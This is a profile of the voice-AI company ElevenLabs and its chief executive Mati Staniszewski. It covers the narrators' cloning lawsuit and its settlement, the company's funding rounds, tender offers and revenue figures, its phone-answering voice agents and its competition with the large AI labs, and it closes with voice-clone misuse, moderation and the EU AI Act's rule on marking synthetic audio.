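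In August 2024 two audiobook narrators, Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett, sued the company in Delaware. *Actors Say AI Co. ElevenLabs Cloned Their Voices* (Pappas, 2024) reports that they accused it of cloning their voices without consent or payment and letting customers use the clones, "Bella" and "Adam", for free. Seven months earlier Staniszewski had been promoting a marketplace where voice actors could offer clones of their voices, keep control of them and earn money from their use.

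The suit accused ElevenLabs of misappropriation and of violating the narrators' right of publicity, the right to control the commercial use of one's identity. It also made claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law that forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works or removing the information that identifies their owners. Those claims concerned how the company had obtained its recordings, a question Staniszewski wouldn't answer.

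The two sides settled after mediation in August 2025. It was the first settlement in any of the 48 copyright lawsuits against AI companies, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Parties in Vacker v. Eleven Labs tell judge they've reached a settlement* (2025). The case ended that November with the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Joint Stipulation of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2025). Under its terms, the plaintiffs cannot bring the same claims again, and each side pays its own costs. Because there was no trial, ElevenLabs did not have to explain in open court where the "Bella" and "Adam" voices came from.

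## Running a multi-billion-dollar company, 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, while the narrators' lawsuit was still unresolved, ElevenLabs raised $180 million in its Series C round at a valuation of $3.3 billion, three times its valuation a year earlier. By September 2026 it was valued at $22 billion. By then investors had bought shares in seven organised sales, and the company received no money from two of them.

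| Date | Sale | Amount | Lead investor | Valuation | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2022 | Pre-seed | $2 million | Credo Ventures | $9 million | New money |
| June 2023 | Series A | $19 million | Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, Andreessen Horowitz | About $100 million | New money |
| January 2024 | Series B | $80 million | Andreessen Horowitz, Friedman, Gross | $1.1 billion | New money |
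| January 2025 | Series C | $180 million | Andreessen Horowitz, ICONIQ | $3.3 billion | New money |
| September 2025 | Staff share sale | $100 million | — | $6.6 billion | Tender offer |
| February 2026 | Series D | $500 million (over $550 million by May) | Sequoia Capital | $11 billion | New money |
| September 2026 | Staff share sale | $300 million | Wellington, T. Rowe Price | $22 billion | Tender offer |

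### Funding rounds and tender offers

In a tender offer, staff and other holders sell existing shares to investors, so the company receives no new money. Employees of a private company may own valuable shares but have nowhere to sell them. A tender lets them sell some without waiting for a stock-market listing or leaving for a firm that pays more. Staniszewski said the 2026 sale would help ElevenLabs hire and keep researchers while it competed with larger AI companies (Dina, *‘Let our people share in some of the value’*, 2026). Existing investors also sold some of the shares.

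Only the funding rounds count towards the money raised. The five rounds up to February 2026 total 2 + 19 + 80 + 180 + 500 = $781 million, matching the figure in eWeek's *Voice AI Startup ElevenLabs Raises $500M at $11B Valuation* (2026). Other totals mix funding rounds with tenders. CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community* gives "over $350 million" for late 2025, when the rounds came to $281 million, so it probably includes the first tender. It also dates that tender to October, a month later than Dina does.

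Sequoia partner Andrew Reed joined the board with the Series D. More investors entered the round in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jamie Foxx, Squid Game Creator Invest in AI Startup ElevenLabs* (2026). They included the chipmaker Nvidia, the actors Jamie Foxx and Eva Longoria, and BlackRock, where Staniszewski had worked as a new graduate. Their investments took the round above $550 million and the company's total funding above $830 million. The Polish state also bought an $11 million stake in 2026. This was a tiny share of the company, and presumably more a gesture of national pride than a way to influence it.

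In late November, Bloomberg reported early talks about another round at a $33 billion valuation, which would start in the first quarter of 2027. Bloomberg's sources were unnamed and ElevenLabs declined to comment, according to Stanciuc's *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation* (2026). Stanciuc also points out that the company tends to choose valuations that are multiples of 11, as every one since the Series B has been. Bargaining alone is unlikely to produce that pattern, so the company and its investors must be choosing a number they like close to what the shares would fetch.

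### What the revenue figures mean

ElevenLabs usually reports annual recurring revenue (ARR), which is its current subscription and contract income projected over a year. A company that earns $10 million from subscriptions this month has an ARR of $120 million, even if it earned almost nothing last month. A fast-growing company's ARR is therefore well above its revenue for the past twelve months.

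ElevenLabs ended 2025 with ARR of more than $330 million. Its revenue over the previous twelve months was reported as $193 million in late 2025. The gap between the two figures is consistent with the growth Staniszewski described at a conference in Paris in July 2026. He said ARR had reached $100 million roughly 20 months after the first model came out in early 2023. It took about ten more months to reach $200 million and another five to reach $300 million, at the end of 2025, according to The Next Web's *ElevenLabs’ CEO on hitting ~$600m revenue and outrunning the AI labs*.

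Counted from January 2023, those milestones fall at about the end of September 2024, July 2025 and December 2025. If ARR rose in a straight line between them, it would have started 2025 at $130 million and averaged $165 million over the first seven months and $250 million over the last five. Each month's revenue is a twelfth of ARR, so revenue for the year would be 165 × 7/12 + 250 × 5/12, or about $200 million. The same calculation for the twelve months to November gives $187 million, so $193 million is about what one would expect.

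ARR had passed $600 million by the summer of 2026. One of Bloomberg's unnamed sources put it at $700 million in November, the latest figure available. Investors have been paying more for each dollar of ARR. The Series D valuation was 33 times ARR, the September tender's was 37 times, and a $33 billion valuation would be 47 times. Stanciuc calls that steep next to the company's peers. She compares it with Synthesia, a London AI video company valued at about 29 times its yearly revenue. Her other example, the French AI company Mistral, supports her point less well, because its €21 billion valuation was more than 50 times the last revenue figure she gives, though that figure was months old.

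### From narration to answering the phone

Most of the early customers were individuals making audiobooks and videos. In an October 2025 interview with TIME (Pillay, 2025, *ElevenLabs CEO Mati Staniszewski on Darth Vader, Competition and Preventing Misuse*), Staniszewski said they outweighed business customers by 90 to 10 at the beginning of 2024, but that the split was now "close to 60/40, 50/50". In September 2026 large organisations brought in 55 percent of revenue, up from 40 percent a year earlier, according to ElevenLabs.

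The company's business with creators also kept growing. If ARR was around $230 million in September 2025, the 60 percent from individuals and small customers was about $140 million. A year later, their share was 45 percent of $600 million, or $270 million. Revenue from these customers had roughly doubled, while corporate revenue had more than tripled. This side of the business also featured more famous voices. ElevenLabs licensed multilingual versions of the actor Matthew McConaughey's voice, supplied a talking Darth Vader for the game Fortnite through Disney, and released an audiobook of *The Odyssey* in an AI version of Michael Caine's voice.

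Voice agents account for much of the corporate growth. When a caller speaks to one, a model transcribes the words, a language model works out a reply using the business's records, and a text-to-speech model reads it out. In an early interview with Sifted, a publication about European start-ups, Staniszewski said that ElevenLabs did not make "the brain LLMs" (large language models), but handled the voice around them. Much of the difficulty is timing. Unlike software that narrates an audiobook, the agent has to tell whether a caller has finished or only paused to find an account number, and it has to stop when the caller interrupts.

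He thought then that such conversations could be the biggest use of the technology in the coming years. His examples were a language tutor and a medical service that reminded patients to take their medicine, asked how they were and sent notes to their doctors. By September 2026 the company's agents were handling more than 15 million conversations a week, three times as many as in February. They dealt with refunds, insurance renewals and medical appointments, and the company's customers included Deutsche Telekom, the payments company Stripe and the insurer Admiral. The governments of Ukraine and Greece had also adopted the agents, and ElevenLabs had signed a memorandum with the British government about using voice AI in public services.

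Some of the company's other figures deserve less weight. It says customers have launched 10 million agents, but 15 million conversations a week is only one or two per agent, so most must be experiments or abandoned. It also says, based on an analysis of its own customers, that voice agents resolve issues 31 percent faster than chat agents, but people may call about different problems than they type about.

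Selling agents has returned Staniszewski to work like his old job at Palantir, since ElevenLabs sends its own engineers and researchers to adapt the agents to each customer. He said these teams learned that people on calls about overdue payments for Klarna and the financial app Revolut were often more honest with an AI than with a person, apparently because they felt less ashamed. They were also brisker and quicker to interrupt.

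In February 2026 Staniszewski described a move from reactive support to "proactive AI agents", which would do more without waiting for a customer to call, according to NDTV's *Why ElevenLabs CEO Mati Staniszewski Sees India As A Strategic Market*. The features he previewed in New York that November included automatic follow-up, such as offering a cancelled medical appointment to someone on the waiting list, and a memory of what returning customers had said. Murphy (2026), writing for the company in *Building the interaction layer for AI*, gives the example of a phone subscriber who mentions that he is moving in March. When he calls in April, the agent asks whether to transfer his service to the new address. That would be convenient, but if people do confide more in machines, businesses will also hold much more private information about them.

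### Small teams and new executives

Staniszewski has tried to keep the company's structure loose. He said in Paris that it worked in teams of five to ten people and had never employed product managers, who in most software firms decide what the engineers build. Instead it puts engineers in nearly every department, including legal and recruitment, where they automate tasks and help colleagues use AI safely. In 2025 it had no formal job titles. jedi.be's *The Future of Audio AI*, a short note on one of his interviews, describes this "titleless organisation" as a way to let people have influence regardless of rank. Palantir disliked titles too, and he may well have picked up the idea there.

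In 2025 he reportedly had about 15 direct reports and interviewed every new hire, both of which get harder as a company grows. According to Sequoia Capital's description of his talk at an investor's event in 2026, the company had just over 400 people. By September it had 800. If both figures are right, it added an average of at least two people every working day, and to keep interviewing every hire he would also have had to interview the candidates it rejected. At 800 people, teams of five to ten would mean 80 to 160 teams.

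In September 2026 Staniszewski hired two executives with conventional titles. Ashley Kramer, who had led enterprise sales at OpenAI, became ElevenLabs' first chief revenue officer. Staniszewski said in the company's announcement (ElevenLabs, 2026) that most of its business now came from large companies, and that Kramer had led many of the kinds of team it served. Six days later Ethan Tandowsky, the finance chief of the Dutch payments company Adyen, took the same job at ElevenLabs. Tandowsky was a member of Adyen's finance team when it listed in 2018 and became its finance chief only in 2023, so The Next Web somewhat overstates his role when it credits him with taking the company public.

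His experience matters because Staniszewski wants to list ElevenLabs on a stock exchange. In September he said he wanted it to be ready within two to two and a half years. In November he said at a Bloomberg conference in London that preparations could start in 2028 (Dina, 2026, *ElevenLabs IPO preparations could start in 2028, says its CEO*). Those remarks suggest a listing in late 2028 at the earliest, and more likely in 2029. Wellington and T. Rowe Price, which led the September tender, mostly own shares in listed companies, so they are natural investors for a company that plans to list.

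Staniszewski reportedly also sits on the board of Klarna, which listed in New York in 2025. That would give him a close view of how a public company works. Klarna is also an ElevenLabs customer, so as a director he would need to stay out of its decisions about voice software.

### Competing with the AI labs

In 2024 Staniszewski played down the threat from large technology companies, saying that audio was far down their list of priorities. That was less convincing by 2026, when OpenAI, Google and others were selling voice products. ElevenLabs was also paying these companies, because its agents often use their language models as the "brain". The Next Web puts the bill at tens of millions of dollars a year.

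Staniszewski now argues that a business that builds its agent with ElevenLabs can choose any company's language model and change it later, whereas an AI lab would rather sell its own. He also believes that speech depends more on clever model design than on computing power, which would limit the advantage of richer rivals. ElevenLabs has more than 1,000 contractors who label audio, and it offers products for particular industries and a large library of voices. Voice actors who license their voices through its marketplace had earned more than $22 million by July 2026.

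The freedom to switch models is probably the strongest part of this. Big companies dislike depending on one supplier, and the best language model changes every few months. But that freedom protects ElevenLabs only while customers think its voices and its handling of conversation are worth paying for separately. A lab could offer good enough speech with its language model at little extra cost.

Cheaper competitors are also a threat. Alibaba's Qwen, whose weights anyone can download, can generate speech and clone voices, and the Californian start-up Fish Audio sells a rival product. Staniszewski acknowledged that some companies try to distil ElevenLabs' technology by training their own models on its output. He said the company had ways to slow them down.

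ElevenLabs is trying to reduce its dependence on the labs. In November it previewed software that sends the easy parts of a conversation to a cheap language model and saves an expensive one for harder tasks. It also plans to help customers adapt open-source language models with their own data and is exploring language models of its own. Revenue growth so far supports Staniszewski's position, though the labs have only recently begun to compete seriously for this market.

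### Passing as human

In 2025 Staniszewski hoped that a voice agent would pass as human by early 2026. ElevenLabs does not appear to have announced any public test in which one did. It released an upgrade that February with faster responses and better turn-taking, and by July he was saying that businesses finally found the agents reliable enough to trust. But he also remarked that callers interrupt a machine more readily, which suggests that they usually know they are talking to one. In November the company was still previewing improvements to how agents decide when to speak. By then an agent could probably have fooled many people on a short, routine call, though doing so in a long conversation is much harder.

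At the Bloomberg conference that month, he said that people today assume they are dealing with a human unless something proves otherwise, but "In the future I think it will be the opposite". He expected this to happen in business within three to five years, so between 2029 and 2031.

He has a commercial interest in the forecast because he sells the agents, but it is plausible if their use keeps growing at close to its present rate. The change could even help against fraud, since people who assume that any unexpected caller might be a machine are harder to fool with a cloned voice. However, honest human callers would then have to prove they are human.

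Staniszewski expects speech to become the main way people use AI, including through headphones and other wearable devices. ElevenLabs already supplies voices for Instagram and Meta's virtual reality platform, and he was open to working on Meta's smart glasses, according to NDTV's *Mati Staniszewski On Why Voice Will Be AI's Dominant Interface In Future*.

### Misuse, regulation and the European marking rule

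Interviewers repeatedly asked Staniszewski about the misuse of voice cloning. In Al Jazeera's *ElevenLabs CEO says voice AI will change everything*, broadcast in February 2026, the presenter Neave Barker had his voice cloned from a short sample, then questioned Staniszewski about fraud, disinformation and psychological operations. Staniszewski also talked about people who had lost their speech and could use a clone to regain something close to their own voice. One user was a member of the US Congress, and another was a bride who said her wedding vows again.

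In Paris the host, Jason Calacanis, said he had found a joke podcast that used a clone of his voice made from his show's archive. Staniszewski replied that ElevenLabs now moderated everything its users generated, checked both the voice and the text, and blocked scams. These controls are much tighter than those at the open launch in January 2023, but nobody outside the company has published figures on how much abuse gets past them.

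Staniszewski seems to have become warier of regulation. In 2024 he wanted governments to create a level playing field and backed a US Senate bill on deceptive campaign advertising. In October 2026 the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi summarized his position as a call for safety testing instead of regulation, with companies pausing or slowing the deployment of technology that proved unsafe. Another version of its headline said he wanted to halt development, which would be a far bigger commitment. These are paraphrases in Malayalam, so their exact wording is weak evidence of what he said.

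The milder version relies heavily on the companies themselves. Somebody has to decide what counts as unsafe, and a company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, a pressure Staniszewski described to The Atlantic in 2024. Safety tests would be much more persuasive if someone other than the developer ran them and could stop a release.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to put a machine-readable mark on synthetic audio, and systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Dina (2026), in *ElevenLabs hires OpenAI's Ashley Kramer as its first chief revenue officer*. ElevenLabs does not seem to have explained publicly how it met the deadline. It most likely used SynthID, the inaudible watermark it adopted in June, which is the kind of mark the law describes.

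For that to be enough, the watermark would have to be in everything the company generates, including audio from the older models that customers still use. The Act also requires marks that work across different systems as far as is technically feasible. ElevenLabs may be weaker on this point, because it is not on the list of companies whose watermarks Google's public detector can read.
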